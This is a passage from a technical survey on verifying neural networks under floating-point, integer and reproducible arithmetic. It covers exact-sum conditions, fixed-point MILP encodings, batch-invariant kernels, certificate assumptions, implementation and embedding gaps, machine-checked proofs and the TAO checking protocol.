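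The verifiers handle missing function definitions in different ways. 2LS gives up when it finds certain function names. CBMC lets most functions return any float32 value, sometimes within a sensible range such as $-1$ to $1$ for the cosine. This covers every possible library, but CBMC can then report a violation that depends on a value no library would return. ESBMC includes the source code of several functions from MUSL, an open-source C library. Missing definitions do not explain every false alarm, since CBMC also produced 24 false alarms on the ReLU-only networks that encode logical formulas. The reported inputs caused no violation when Manino and colleagues ran them.

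Manino and colleagues then added the library's source code to the benchmark programs, so that the verifiers could analyse it along with the network. With MUSL, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, while their correct verdicts hardly changed. Other tools did worse. CPAChecker's wrong verdicts rose from 0 to 17 and PeSCo's from 10 to 45, and three verifiers stopped giving any answers.

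Using a particular library's code also ties the proof to that library. MUSL guarantees correct rounding for the square root but only small errors for other functions. Manino and colleagues also tried CORE-MATH, which rounds its functions correctly, so a proof that uses it would hold for any other correctly rounded library. The benchmark's expected answers assume correct rounding too. However, CORE-MATH is harder to analyse because it often computes in double precision before rounding to float32, and its sine and cosine use 128-bit arithmetic, which most of the verifiers do not support.

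## Exact, integer and reproducible arithmetic

A developer who can choose the weights or the kernels can avoid much of the work of modelling every rounding, in some cases by making the real-valued and float32 networks compute the same function.

### Sums that never round

Float32 represents every whole number up to $2^{24}$, so a program that adds small integers in float32 makes no rounding errors in any order. *Spec2Weights* extends this fact to fractions and to whole networks. Suppose a unit's inputs are all multiples of one power of two and its weights are all multiples of another. Every product is then a multiple of $q$, the product of those two powers. Let the bias be a multiple of $q$ as well, and count the unit's terms in steps of $q$:

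$$M = \frac{1}{q}\Big(\sum_j |w_j x_j| + |b|\Big).$$

If $M \le 2^{24}$ and $q$ lies between $2^{-149}$ and $2^{103}$, every partial sum is exact in every summation order, with or without fused multiply-add (FMA).

The condition makes the arithmetic exact. A partial sum adds some of the terms, so it is a whole number of steps, at most $M$ in absolute value. That number fits into the 24-bit significand, so the partial sum is a float32 number and correct rounding returns it unchanged. Each product is exact for the same reason. ReLU maps multiples of $q$ to multiples of $q$, so the argument repeats in the next layer with $q$ as the input spacing. If every unit meets the condition for every input in a region, the real-valued network, every fixed-order float32 network and the any-order network all agree there. Checking the property by running the float32 program on every input in the region, in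 any one order, then proves it for all orders.

Take the neuron $0.75x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 1.25x_3 + 0.125$, with inputs between 0 and 1 in multiples of $1/256$. Its weights are 3, −2 and 5 quarters, so $q = 1/1024$ and the bias is 128 steps. The largest possible $M$ is

$$(3 + 2 + 5) \times 256 + 128 = 2{,}688,$$

far below the limit of 16,777,216. With weights no larger than these, the neuron could have about 13,000 inputs and still never round. The limit itself is sharp, because the sum $2^{24} + 1$ exceeds it by one step and float32 rounds it. For the three-term neuron, $M$ is $2^{25} + 1$.

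Ordinary trained networks are far from meeting the condition, because training leaves weights that use all 24 bits of the significand. Even for a weight of 0.01, the nearest float32 number is $5{,}368{,}709 \times 2^{-29}$. If inputs are multiples of $1/256$, an input of 1 then gives a product of 1.4 billion steps, about 80 times the limit. Dividing 8-bit pixel values by 255, a common way to scale them, similarly fills the significand of most inputs, while dividing by 256 does not. Depth also reduces the available range, because each layer's fractional bits make the grid finer. If the inputs are integers and every weight has two fractional bits, then after ten layers $2^{24}$ steps cover only magnitudes up to 16.

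*Spec2Weights* therefore uses networks built without training. A language model reads a plain-language description of a task and writes a short program that sets every weight, usually to a small integer or a short binary fraction. Of 15 such networks, 12 were certified exact on every input in a stated domain, one of them after a wrong constant was corrected. The table shows five of the 12.

| Task | Inputs covered | Largest $M$ in any layer |
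|---|---|---|
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 327,680 | 1,279 |
| Day of the week | all dates from 1600 to 2399 | 1,297,920 |
| Routing of network packets | all $2^{32}$ addresses | 131,072 |
| Card-number checksum | all $10^{16}$ digit strings | 44,405 |
| Detecting check in chess | boards with one white king and no adjacent kings | 78,085 |

The checksum network has too many possible inputs, $10^{16}$ strings, to run on each one, so the certifier processes the digits one position at a time and merges all strings that give the hidden units the same sums and require the same answer. Only 145 combinations remain at the end, and the check takes a tenth of a second. This merging works because the sums are exact integers.

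Eleven of the 12 certificates rely on exact sums throughout. The twelfth network reads Roman numerals and has weights such as 0.01 in its last layer, so its certificate uses an error bound built from $\gamma_n$. The total error is at most 0.0088, and any error below 0.5 leaves the answer correct. A network that computes income tax also has such weights. In exact arithmetic it is within \$0.021 of the true tax, but the bound that covers every summation order allows an error of \$1.90. In PyTorch's order, the error was at most \$0.18 at every whole-dollar income. The other two networks perform statistical tasks that have no exact answer to check against.

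These certificates require little computation partly because the tasks are simple rules. *Spec2Weights* acknowledges that an ordinary program is simpler than a network for implementing a rule on its own. The method makes more sense for an accelerator that can only run networks, or for a model that combines trained parts with exact ones.

The theorem needs IEEE 754 arithmetic in binary32 or a wider format, with subnormal numbers kept. Several common settings therefore invalidate it:

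- matrix units that convert their inputs to TF32;
- automatic conversion of layers to half precision or bfloat16 ("autocast");
- compiler options that let the program reorder operations into a lower precision;
- Winograd and FFT convolution.

TF32 can cause an error in the neuron above, even with such simple weights. For $x_1 = 255/256$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$, the neuron's exact output is 2,173 steps, which needs 12 significant bits. TF32 has 11, so the next layer would receive 2,172 or 2,174 instead. The proof carries over to shorter formats if nothing overflows and the limit is lowered from $2^{24}$ to $2^{11}$ for half precision or $2^8$ for bfloat16. One of the certified networks measures distances in a maze by repeating the same update. In float32 it is exact for up to 1.39 million repetitions, but in a test on a 40-cell corridor it made its first error at repetition 684 in half precision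 and at repetition 88 in bfloat16.

### Integer and fixed-point networks

Many small processors have no floating-point unit, so developers convert networks to integer arithmetic to run on them. Integer addition does not round, so the order of a sum matters only if a partial sum leaves the range of the format. Even then, arithmetic that wraps around gives the same total in every order, although that total is wrong if the true total is out of range. With *saturating* arithmetic, which replaces an out-of-range result with the nearest representable one, the total can depend on the order. With 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, $(100 + 100) - 100$ gives 27, while $100 + (100 - 100)$ gives 100.

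A fixed-point format stores a fraction as an integer and leaves the scale implicit. With $F$ fractional bits, the integer $n$ stands for $n/2^F$. The format Q4.4, for instance, has four integer bits (including the sign) and four fractional bits, so its step is $1/16$. The product of two such numbers has $2F$ fractional bits, and the program has to shift it back. Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, describe a layer as

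$$z_\ell = \mathrm{relu}\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big(\lfloor 2^{-F}(W_\ell z_{\ell-1} + b_\ell) \rfloor\big)\Big),$$

where every symbol except $2^{-F}$ stands for integers, $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down and clip saturates. The program computes the whole sum exactly and then rounds once. A first-layer unit with 784 inputs therefore has one rounding, where the float32 version has 1,568.

With so few roundings, a verifier can model each of them exactly. Mistry and colleagues translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be integers. MILP solvers have no operation for rounding down, so the translation expresses it with two inequalities. If $\eta$ is the sum after division by $2^F$, the rounded value is an integer variable $\zeta$ with

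$$\eta - c \le \zeta \le \eta, \qquad 1 - 2^{-F} \le c < 1.$$

The fractional part of $\eta$ is a multiple of $2^{-F}$, so it is at most $1 - 2^{-F}$ and the interval contains $\lfloor\eta\rfloor$. The interval is shorter than 1, so it contains no other integer. For example, shifting 55 right by two places gives $\eta = 13.75$, and $c = 0.75$ gives $13 \le \zeta \le 13.75$, so the integer $\zeta$ must be 13. Clipping and ReLU are minimum and maximum operations, which the translation expresses with extra binary variables.

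The translation is exact, but Mistry and colleagues solve it with Gurobi, which MIPVerify also uses. Gurobi works in double precision and accepts a value as an integer if it is within a small tolerance of an integer. Rounding inside the verifier could therefore still produce false certificates.

In experiments on handwritten digits, the MILP solver settled 290 of 315 robustness questions with one processor thread and all 315 with eight. The largest networks had 512 hidden units. An earlier method, which translates the arithmetic into operations on individual bits, ran out of time or memory on all 315. The bit-level method did better on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. It ran out of time on 5 of 180 questions, compared with 40 for the MILP method with one thread and 20 with eight. The MILP method's digit results compare well with those of the C verifiers,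 most of which solved nothing on float32 networks of similar size, but the properties and time limits were different.

Jia and Rinard proposed a way to get integer behaviour from a floating-point kernel. Restrict all activations to multiples of $s_0$ and all weights to multiples of $s_1$, and let $E$ be a very loose bound on the kernel's error. The exact sum is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. If

$$s_0 s_1 > 2E,$$

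the computed sum is closer to the exact one than to any other multiple, so rounding it to the nearest multiple removes the error completely. The program still has to round the result to a multiple of $s_0$ before the next layer, but that step acts on exact values and a verifier can model it like the shift in a fixed-point network.

For a direct float32 sum, this condition is stricter than the one in *Spec2Weights*. If $E$ comes from the any-order bound for 784 products, the absolute values of the terms can add up to only about 10,700 steps, compared with 16.8 million for sums that never round. The proposal is more useful for kernels such as Winograd convolution, which may have a known error bound but do not compute exact results. Jia and Rinard did not test the proposal, but they noted that existing tools already provide sound and complete verification for an extreme case, binarised networks,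 whose weights and activations take only two values.

Quantising a network to fixed-point numbers changes its weights and replaces each linear segment with steps, so a proof about the original network does not automatically hold for the quantised one. Mistry and colleagues give a small example with two inputs, the first between 2.09375 and 3. The floating-point network's output is always at least 2.09375, but the Q4.4 version, which stores numbers in sixteenths, can return 2.0625. The difference comes from the input conversion, because 2.09375 is 33.5 sixteenths and the program rounds it down to 33.

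The format also limits which regions a property can describe. In one study, one of the networks came with a robustness radius of 0.05, which is smaller than the step of Q4.4, so the researchers used a format with five fractional bits. A developer who plans to deploy an integer network should therefore quantise first and verify the result. Reachability for the quantised network is still NP-complete for linear conditions and a fixed width. Quantisation can make the network less accurate or less robust, and the verifier can detect the loss of robustness but cannot repair it.

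### Kernels that keep one order

Trained networks in floating point have to round, but their kernels can round the same way every time. Most of the recent work on this concerns servers for large language models, where developers want repeatable evaluations and training runs rather than proofs. They aim for *batch invariance*, meaning that the output bits for one request do not depend on the other requests in the batch.

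*CoRun* (2026) explains how batch size affects the way a GPU kernel brackets its sums. When a batch has few requests, the GPU has processing units to spare, so the kernel divides each long sum among several of them and combines the partial results. With many requests, this division is unnecessary, and the sum is bracketed differently. A batch-invariant kernel uses the same bracketing for every batch size, even where dividing the sum only adds work.

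That extra work can slow computation substantially. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a batch-invariant matrix multiplication reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's standard library on the same GPU. In a server using such kernels, one request that needed a reproducible answer slowed the whole batch and cut throughput by 56 per cent.

More recent systems avoid most of this overhead. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detent* that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but that the server chooses among them according to the batch. Before the server starts, their system fixes the few values that determine this choice. Six values were enough for the language model Llama-3.1-70B. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) keep the standard kernels and fix the shape of the batch. They always process the same number of requests together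 and pad each one to a set length, so the batch shape never causes the kernels to change their order of operations.

| Method | Baseline | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, deterministic mode (Xin and colleagues) | SGLang, standard settings | 1.59 to 6.34 times the latency |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode (Xin and colleagues) | vLLM, standard settings | 2.83 to 10.3 times the latency |
| Fixed kernel choice (Xin and colleagues) | same server, standard settings | 1.01 to 1.22 times the latency |
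| Fixed batch shape (Qi and colleagues) | ordinary batching in PyTorch | 0.5 to 0.8 per cent more latency |

SGLang and vLLM are widely used programs for serving language models. Latency in the first three rows means the median time per output token. The largest slowdowns come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. The last row uses a different baseline and different models, so it does not show that a fixed batch shape adds the least overhead.

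A fixed shape does not always make outputs reproducible. Qi and colleagues ran the same prompt repeatedly on an NVIDIA H100 with a batch size of 1 and got different texts, because one of NVIDIA's attention routines varied between runs. At the 280th token, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the two leading candidates. After they disabled that routine, the outputs matched bit for bit. Their guarantee therefore requires testing that every operation repeats exactly on the machine being used.

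A reproducible kernel makes $r(x; \theta, \mathcal{E})$ an ordinary function instead of a set of possible outputs. The verifier still needs a description of that function, starting with the summation order in every layer. Xin and colleagues found that the source code doesn't show which kernels agree. Two settings of one attention kernel disagreed on 31 of 32 output values, while 18 settings of another kernel agreed on every bit. A tool such as FPRev might recover the summation orders, but the description must also include the number formats, how tensor cores truncate bits within a group of terms, and the rounding of functions such as the exponential. Fixing the order doesn't simplify any of these, but it permits smaller constants than $\gamma_n$ in an error bound.

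The function is also specific to one installation. In Xin and colleagues' system, outputs match only for the same model, hardware, software and fixed values. Dividing the model among a different number of GPUs or retuning the server for new traffic can change the outputs. Some 8-bit formats also make the other requests in a batch part of the function's input, whatever the summation order, because the server scales every request's numbers by a factor calculated from the whole batch.

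### Hardware for real arithmetic

The remaining option is to keep the proof about real numbers and change the machine's arithmetic to match it. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered an exact implementation of a network. In *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026) aim to provide such an implementation for small devices.

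*Lazy* arithmetic computes the most significant digits of a number first and computes more only when a later step requires them. This suits neural networks because they use little of each number. ReLU requires the sign of a sum before its value, and max pooling requires finding which of several values is largest. Ordinary addition starts with the least significant digits, so the sign of a long sum is certain only at the end.

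Exact arithmetic can represent a number as a stream of binary digits that can be −1, 0 or 1. Negative digits allow later digits to correct earlier ones, so an adder can output its first digit after reading only a few digits of each input. If a stream begins just after the binary point and its first digit is 1, the number lies between 0 and 1, because the remaining digits can subtract at most one half. ReLU can then pass the number on without waiting for those digits. If the first digit is −1, ReLU can return zero and the program can skip the rest of the sum.

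Equal numbers are the difficult case because their leading digits never show either one to be larger, so the comparison has to continue until both run out of digits. Kushner and colleagues measured how often this matters in an image classifier. Their software represents each number as a list of 8-bit floating-point numbers, most significant first, and the table shows how many of these each comparison needed.

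| Layer type | Comparisons | Average | Needed more than one | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution with ReLU | 5,290,000 | 1.004 | 0.4% | 2 |
| Max pooling | 3,630,000 | 1.229 | 18.3% | 1,151 |

The very long comparisons were between exactly equal values that the network had computed in different ways. In max pooling this work is wasted, since either value is the correct maximum. At the output, a proof of robustness would also limit the hardware's work, because if every real-valued margin in the ball is at least $\mu$, the comparison of the scores must end within a number of digits that depends on $\mu$.

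The software is complete and shows that the method works, but Kushner and colleagues say that lazy computation in software has significant overhead. They are still designing the hardware, a *systolic array* (a grid of simple processing cells that pass data to their neighbours) that splits two double-precision numbers into digit streams and adds them from the most significant digit. They are also exploring how to chain these adders to perform the matrix multiplications that networks need, and they propose storing the leading digits in triplicate to protect them against bit flips. They give no speed, size or energy figures for the hardware, so it is too early to say whether running the real-valued network itself on a device would be practical.

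## What a certificate says about a running system

A real-arithmetic proof would apply directly to hardware that computed the network in exact real arithmetic. On today's machines, "robust" means something different depending on whether the verifier targets real-number or floating-point semantics, and both meanings depend on facts about the system that the verifier does not check.

### One classifier, four certificates

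Suppose a developer trains a digit classifier with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and ten scores. It labels the image $x^*$ as a 7, and the developer wants a certificate for a Euclidean radius of 0.3. With its assumptions written out, the certificate for the real-valued network is:

> For every vector of 784 real numbers within 0.3 of $x^*$, the network with the weights in this file, evaluated in exact real arithmetic, scores class 7 higher than any other class, provided that the verifier interpreted the file correctly and made no other errors.

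For the fixed-order float32 network it is:

> For every vector of 784 float32 numbers within 0.3 of $x^*$, the network with the weights in this file gives class 7 a higher score than any other class. This holds if the network adds each unit's products from left to right and the bias last, and if each multiplication and each addition rounds separately to the nearest binary32 number, with ties to even and subnormal numbers kept. The result also depends on the verifier having interpreted the file correctly and made no other errors.

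The any-order certificate replaces one clause and keeps the rest:

> The network with the weights in this file gives class 7 a higher score than any other class for every vector of 784 float32 numbers within 0.3 of $x^*$, regardless of the order in which it adds the terms of each unit. This assumes that each multiplication and each addition rounds separately to the nearest binary32 number, with ties to even and subnormal numbers kept, and that the verifier interpreted the file correctly and made no errors of its own.

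The certificate for a kernel has to name the installation:

> When version V of the library runs this file on GPU model G, at batch size 1 and with the recorded settings, it scores class 7 above every other class for every vector of 784 float32 numbers within 0.3 of $x^*$. This holds provided that the library always selects the same routines, that the verifier's model of those routines matches them bit for bit on every such input, and that the verifier interpreted the file correctly and made no other errors.

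To apply any of these certificates to a running system, the developer must know that the program loads the verified weights and that the inputs to the first layer lie in the certified region. The real-valued certificate also requires a proof that rounding does not change the predicted class anywhere in that region.

An engineer can check some of these assumptions more easily than others, and several can stop holding after routine maintenance:

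| Assumption | Possible check | Library update | New batch size | Different GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program loads the verified weights | compare checksums | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Verifier and runtime interpret the file alike | compare outputs on test inputs | can break it | no effect | no effect |
| Products use binary32, not TF32 | multiply by an identity matrix | can break it | can break it | can break it |
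| Subnormal numbers are kept | halve $2^{-126}$ | can break it | can break it | can break it |
| Sums run from left to right | recover the order with FPRev | can break it | can break it | can break it |
| The kernel model matches the kernel | compare bits on many inputs | can break it | can break it | can break it |
| The verifier made no errors | check its proof with a second program | no effect | no effect | no effect |

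The identity-matrix test uses a matrix that contains $1 + 2^{-12}$. Float32 multiplication returns this entry unchanged, but TF32 has too few significant bits for it, so a kernel that converts its inputs to TF32 returns 1. Another test halves $2^{-126}$. The result is subnormal, so a flush-to-zero machine returns zero. The engineer must run these tests with the array shapes and batch size of the deployed system, because the library selects kernels by shape.

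A checksum is conclusive, but comparing a kernel with its model is not, because no feasible number of tests covers every input in the ball. The any-order certificate does not depend on the summation order, so it remains valid if the batch size changes, as long as the new kernel still follows IEEE 754.

### The implementation gap

Before deployment, an exporter usually writes the trained network to a file, which both the verifier and the runtime that executes the network read. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the difference between the verified file and the running implementation the *implementation gap*. They point out that nothing translates the file back into the original program, and that most verification papers assume without comment that a guarantee for one extends to the other.

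The file is usually in the ONNX format, which stores the weights and a graph of operators such as matrix multiplication, convolution and ReLU. The graph fixes the order of the layers by showing which operators use which results. The order of the 784 additions inside a unit depends on how the operator is implemented, so the graph does not record it.

Even the real-valued meaning of an ONNX file is partly informal. When Cordeiro and colleagues consulted the ONNX documentation in 2024, it explained what convolution computes only by saying, "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For details of several operators, it referred readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow. A verifier and a runtime could therefore treat the border of an image differently. The certificate would then be about a different real-valued network from the one being run, and changing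 the arithmetic used in verification would not fix the mismatch. Exporters can cause the same kind of error, since those that record one run of a program can miss branches that the run did not take, as George and colleagues note.

The runtime may also rewrite the graph for speed. In a trained network, batch normalisation multiplies each output of a convolution by a constant and adds another constant, and a runtime can fold the multiplication into the convolution's weights. Over the reals, $(wx)s = (ws)x$. In float32, take $w = x = 1 + 2^{-12}$ and $s = 3$:

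$$(w \otimes x) \otimes s = 3 + 3 \cdot 2^{-11}, \qquad (w \otimes s) \otimes x = 3 + 3 \cdot 2^{-11} + 2^{-22}.$$

This example contains no sum, so reordering cannot explain the difference. A proof that covers every summation order of the exported graph does not cover the rewritten graph.

Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, shows how much an operator's source code can matter. It divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding a constant to every score does not change the result over the reals, so an implementation that first subtracts the largest score computes the same real function as a direct one. In float32, however, the direct implementation overflows and returns NaN for scores of 100 and 99, while the one that subtracts first returns about 0.73 and 0.27.

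According to Cordeiro and colleagues, PyTorch and Keras let users fix which algorithm an operator uses, while the ONNX runtime does not. They also describe a new working group preparing a version of ONNX for safety-related systems. Defining each operator precisely over the reals would define the real-valued network. To define a float32 target, the format would also have to specify number formats, summation order and permitted rewrites.

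### The embedding gap

A network's inputs are vectors of numbers, but the system around it deals with pixels, distances and switches. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, write the complete program as $s(u \circ f \circ e)$. The function $e$ converts the system's data into the network's input, $f$ is the network, $u$ converts its output back, and $s$ is the rest of the program. A proof about the system then has three parts:

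1. If the converted network $u \circ f \circ e$ has property $\Phi$, the system is safe.
2. If a network has property $\Xi$, its converted version has property $\Phi$.
3. The trained network $f$ has property $\Xi$.

Neural network verifiers prove only that $f$ has property $\Xi$. Proof assistants are well suited to showing that $\Phi$ makes the system safe. The *embedding gap* is the missing link between $\Xi$ and $\Phi$, which neither kind of tool handles well.

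For the digit classifier, $e$ divides each 8-bit pixel by 255. A Euclidean radius of 0.3 then allows one pixel to change by 76 of its 255 brightness steps, or all 784 pixels to change by two steps each. A verifier usually considers every real value between the steps as well. A proof of robustness for this larger region also covers every 8-bit image within the radius, but a counterexample may depend on pixel values that no 8-bit image can contain. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the same problem for a yes-or-no input that the system encodes as 1 or 0, where a verifier may report a violation at 0.97.

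The conversion also rounds. For a pixel value of 3, dividing by 255 in float32 gives a different number from multiplying by the float32 value of 1/255. The two results are neighbouring float32 numbers, so the difference rarely matters, but the certificate's region has to include the one the program produces. Other parts of the input pipeline can have much larger effects. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that found a 6 per cent difference in accuracy across complete image-recognition pipelines, including camera noise and image processing.

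Daggitt and colleagues work through a controller that keeps a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. The controller receives the current reading $r_t$ and the previous reading $r_{t-1}$ and returns a change in velocity $c_t$. The property $\Phi$ is that, for readings between −3.25 and 3.25,

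$$|\delta_t| < 1.25, \qquad \delta_t = c_t + 2r_t - r_{t-1}.$$

Let $w_t$ be the wind speed and $n_t$ the sensor error. Substituting the rules for position and velocity into each other gives the car's next distance from the centre of the road:

$$p_{t+1} = (w_{t+1} - w_t) + n_{t-1} - 2n_t + \delta_t.$$

Its absolute value is below $1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 = 3$, so the car stays on the road. The proof uses the full width of the road, so it leaves no room for error.

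The proof also treats every quantity as an exact rational number. The conversion $e$ turns a reading $r$ into $(r + 4)/8$. In float32, the addition can be off by $2^{-22}$, so the network in effect receives a slightly different reading. Two such errors can change $\delta_t$ by up to $3 \cdot 2^{-22}$, about 0.0000007. The limit on the car's position becomes 3.0000007, and the proof no longer works, although the car would leave the road by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The developer can fix this by verifying $|\delta_t| < 1.249$, which leaves a millimetre for rounding in the conversion and the network together.

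Vehicle, a language by Daggitt and colleagues, lets a developer state $\Phi$ in metres and include the conversion in the specification. It generates the network property for the verifier and exports the verified result to the proof assistant Agda. This closes the embedding gap over the rationals but does not solve the separate problem of rounding.

### What machine-checked proofs leave to trust

TorchLean addresses the implementation gap by keeping the network in one system. The developer defines the network in the proof assistant Lean, and TorchLean translates it into a single graph of operations that it uses for execution, training and bound calculations. Networks from ONNX files still pass through an unverified Python converter.

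Lean can run float32 operations through its built-in number type, but its logic contains no definition of their results, so nobody can prove anything about them without extra assumptions. George and colleagues therefore wrote two float32 models of their own. IEEE32Exec computes binary32 results bit by bit, including signed zeros, subnormal numbers, infinities and NaNs. The other model performs each operation on real numbers and then rounds, which is the form that error analysis needs. For each core operation, they prove that the two models agree. For addition, if $\mathrm{real}(x)$ is the real number that the bit pattern $x$ stands for, the theorem is

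$$\mathrm{real}(x \oplus y) = \mathrm{round}\big(\mathrm{real}(x) + \mathrm{real}(y)\big),$$

as long as the result is finite. They extend this to whole expressions whose operations all stay finite. An error bound for the rounding model therefore also holds for the bit-level model, once a separate argument has excluded overflow.

The theorem does not cover GPUs. TorchLean can call GPU kernels, but it treats their agreement with the float32 model as an assumption,

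$$\mathrm{native}_\tau(x) \approx [\![\tau]\!]_{\texttt{Float32}}(x),$$

for each operator $\tau$. The assumption has conditions of its own, among them the number type, memory layout, rounding mode and summation order. Because the agreement is only approximate, an exact theorem about the right-hand side does not transfer to the left without a deviation bound. Running IEEE32Exec in place of the GPU would remove the assumption, but it is very slow. One stage of a controller experiment took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in IEEE32Exec.

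TorchLean also accepts bounds from outside verifiers and rechecks them in Lean. On 30 properties of a digit classifier, a GPU program found bounds that would prove 13, while TorchLean's own methods proved 6. The GPU results count as proved only after Lean replays them, and in this experiment the replay used Lean's built-in floating-point type, so the check relied on arithmetic outside Lean's logic.

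Murray takes different parts on trust. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theorems about float32 execution, which rest on ten axioms about the spectral norm (that it exists and has nine standard properties) and on the usual axioms of Rocq's library. But the experimental results come from a Python program of about 2,000 lines that Rocq has not checked. On three networks, the real-arithmetic part of this certifier gives exactly the same outputs as the verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues. The evidence for the floating-point part is a careful audit.

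Murray used generative AI to develop both the proofs and the Python program. This matters less for the proofs, because Rocq checks every step and a reader needs to examine only the definitions, axioms and theorem statements. The program has no comparable safeguard, so a coding error could produce a false certificate.

The verifier Marabou can produce a proof of its answer, which a much simpler program then checks. Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a second checker, written in the language of the proof system Imandra, that uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly.

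| Work | What the machine-checked part covers | What remains outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Tobler and colleagues | a certifier program for the real-valued network | rounding in the network |
| Murray | theorems about float32 execution | the certifier program, the runtime's arithmetic |
| George and colleagues | the meaning of the graph, the link between two float32 models | GPU kernels, imported files, Lean's built-in floating point |

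### Checking a single run with TAO

None of these proofs shows which network a cloud provider actually ran. TAO, the protocol of Yao and colleagues, addresses this by comparing a run with a second run, one operator at a time:

1. The model's owner publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and the graph, together with a tolerance for each operator.
2. A provider runs the model and publishes a fingerprint of the input and output.
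3. During a waiting period, anyone can rerun the model and dispute a result that differs by more than the tolerance. The two sides then split the graph repeatedly and compare intermediate results, until they have isolated one operator whose inputs they agree on.
4. If the provider's result for that operator lies outside a worst-case rounding bound, the provider loses a deposit. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the result is within the published tolerance.

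To set the tolerances, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs on four types of GPU and compared the outputs of every operator. For each operator they recorded the distribution of the differences, took the largest values over all inputs and pairs of GPUs, and multiplied them by three. The models have 1,000 to 5,000 operators, so repeatedly halving the graph isolates a single operator in 11 to 13 rounds. In a dispute, the challenger does 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of an ordinary run.

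They also tested whether a dishonest provider could change the prediction while keeping every operator within its limits. No attack succeeded under the measured tolerances, even after a further tripling. When the limits were deterministic worst-case rounding bounds, attacks on the language model BERT-large succeeded in 15 to 59 per cent of attempts, depending on how close the target class was to the predicted one. These results are weak evidence about honest runs, because an attacker chooses errors far more harmful than ordinary rounding. They do show that a computation can stay within a valid error bound at every operator and still return the wrong class.

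TAO therefore complements a proof without replacing any part of it. A successful check is evidence that the provider used the published weights and graph for one input. It gives no information about the other inputs in a ball, and it compares one floating-point run with another, not with the real-valued network. To connect the check to the proof, someone would have to calculate how the tolerances accumulate through the network and prove that the margins exceed the accumulated tolerance. Yao and colleagues consider this calculation impractical for deep models. For choices between nearly equal scores, they suggest that the owner publish a tie-breaking rule in advance.

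Most runs may go unchecked. A result becomes final if nobody disputes it during the waiting period, and the protocol relies on random audits and the threat of losing the deposit. A new GPU or library can also push honest results outside the tolerances until the owner measures them again.

### The case for targeting the deployed computation

The argument for verifying the deployed computation instead of the real-valued network has four premises:

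1. People use a certificate to predict how a system will behave.
2. The system's behaviour depends on what the deployed program computes, including its rounding.
3. A property can be true of the real-valued network and false of the deployed program.
4. Only direct reasoning about the deployed program can rule this out.

It concludes that the deployed program should be the target.

A researcher comparing two training methods may use certificates only to learn which one produces more robust networks, and changes in the seventh decimal place are irrelevant to that. But anyone who relies on the system's behaviour needs to know about the deployed computation, which may not be a single function. It changes with updates, and on a shared GPU it can change between two runs.

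Jia and Rinard, Szász and colleagues, and Murray have shown that a certificate that holds in real arithmetic can be false for the floating-point program. Murray found false certificates for test images at standard radii only after altering the networks. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and these counterexamples used ordinary pixel values, so neither an accuracy test nor a restriction to 8-bit pixels would have exposed the problem.

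The weakest part of the argument is its claim that only direct reasoning is enough. Murray's check starts from the real-valued network and still proves robustness for float32 execution. Cordeiro and colleagues also consider it equally acceptable to verify the actual program or to extend a guarantee to it. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that a certificate must be proven to hold for the deployed computation, whether directly or by extension. Where no verifier has a usable deviation bound, as with half precision or tensor cores, direct reasoning may be the only option for now. This could change, since Murray notes that an error analysis already exists for hardware that multiplies in half precision and adds in float32.

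The real-valued network is the most practical starting point. It depends only on the weights and the meaning of the operators, so a certificate remains true after any change of library, batch size or GPU. The largest and fastest verifiers use it, and many proofs about surrounding systems, including the one about the car, assume exact arithmetic. The certificate proves nothing about the running program until it is combined with an error bound for the hardware. Other people can do this later for their own hardware if the verifier also establishes how large the margins are.

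Any-order float32 suits a classifier that has to run on many machines. One certificate covers every GPU and batch size that stays within the error model, so nobody needs to find out the summation order. However, the bounds are looser, and the classifier runs more slowly because the error model excludes many of the fastest kernels. After every update, the engineer also has to check that the library has not switched to an excluded kernel.

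A proof about one kernel describes the running system most closely. It can establish properties that have no margin to absorb an error bound, such as exact monotonicity, and cover hardware that departs from IEEE 754. It is poorly suited to a cloud service whose software changes every few weeks, but works better for a small embedded controller that may run the same program on the same processor for years.

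Changing the arithmetic can make several of these targets coincide. If machines compute sums exactly, or use integers that stay in range and share a rule for rescaling results, one certificate covers many of them. However, the developer has to redesign or quantise the network before verifying it, which may reduce its accuracy. Reproducible kernels don't require changes to the weights, but a certificate for them still applies to only one installation.

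### Aviation guidance on the implemented model

Aviation regulators have to approve the equipment that flies, so the difference between a trained model and its implementation matters to them in practice. The main industry document is ED-324, or ARP6983, a process standard for developing and certifying aeronautical products that use AI. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is writing it with the American engineering organisation SAE International.

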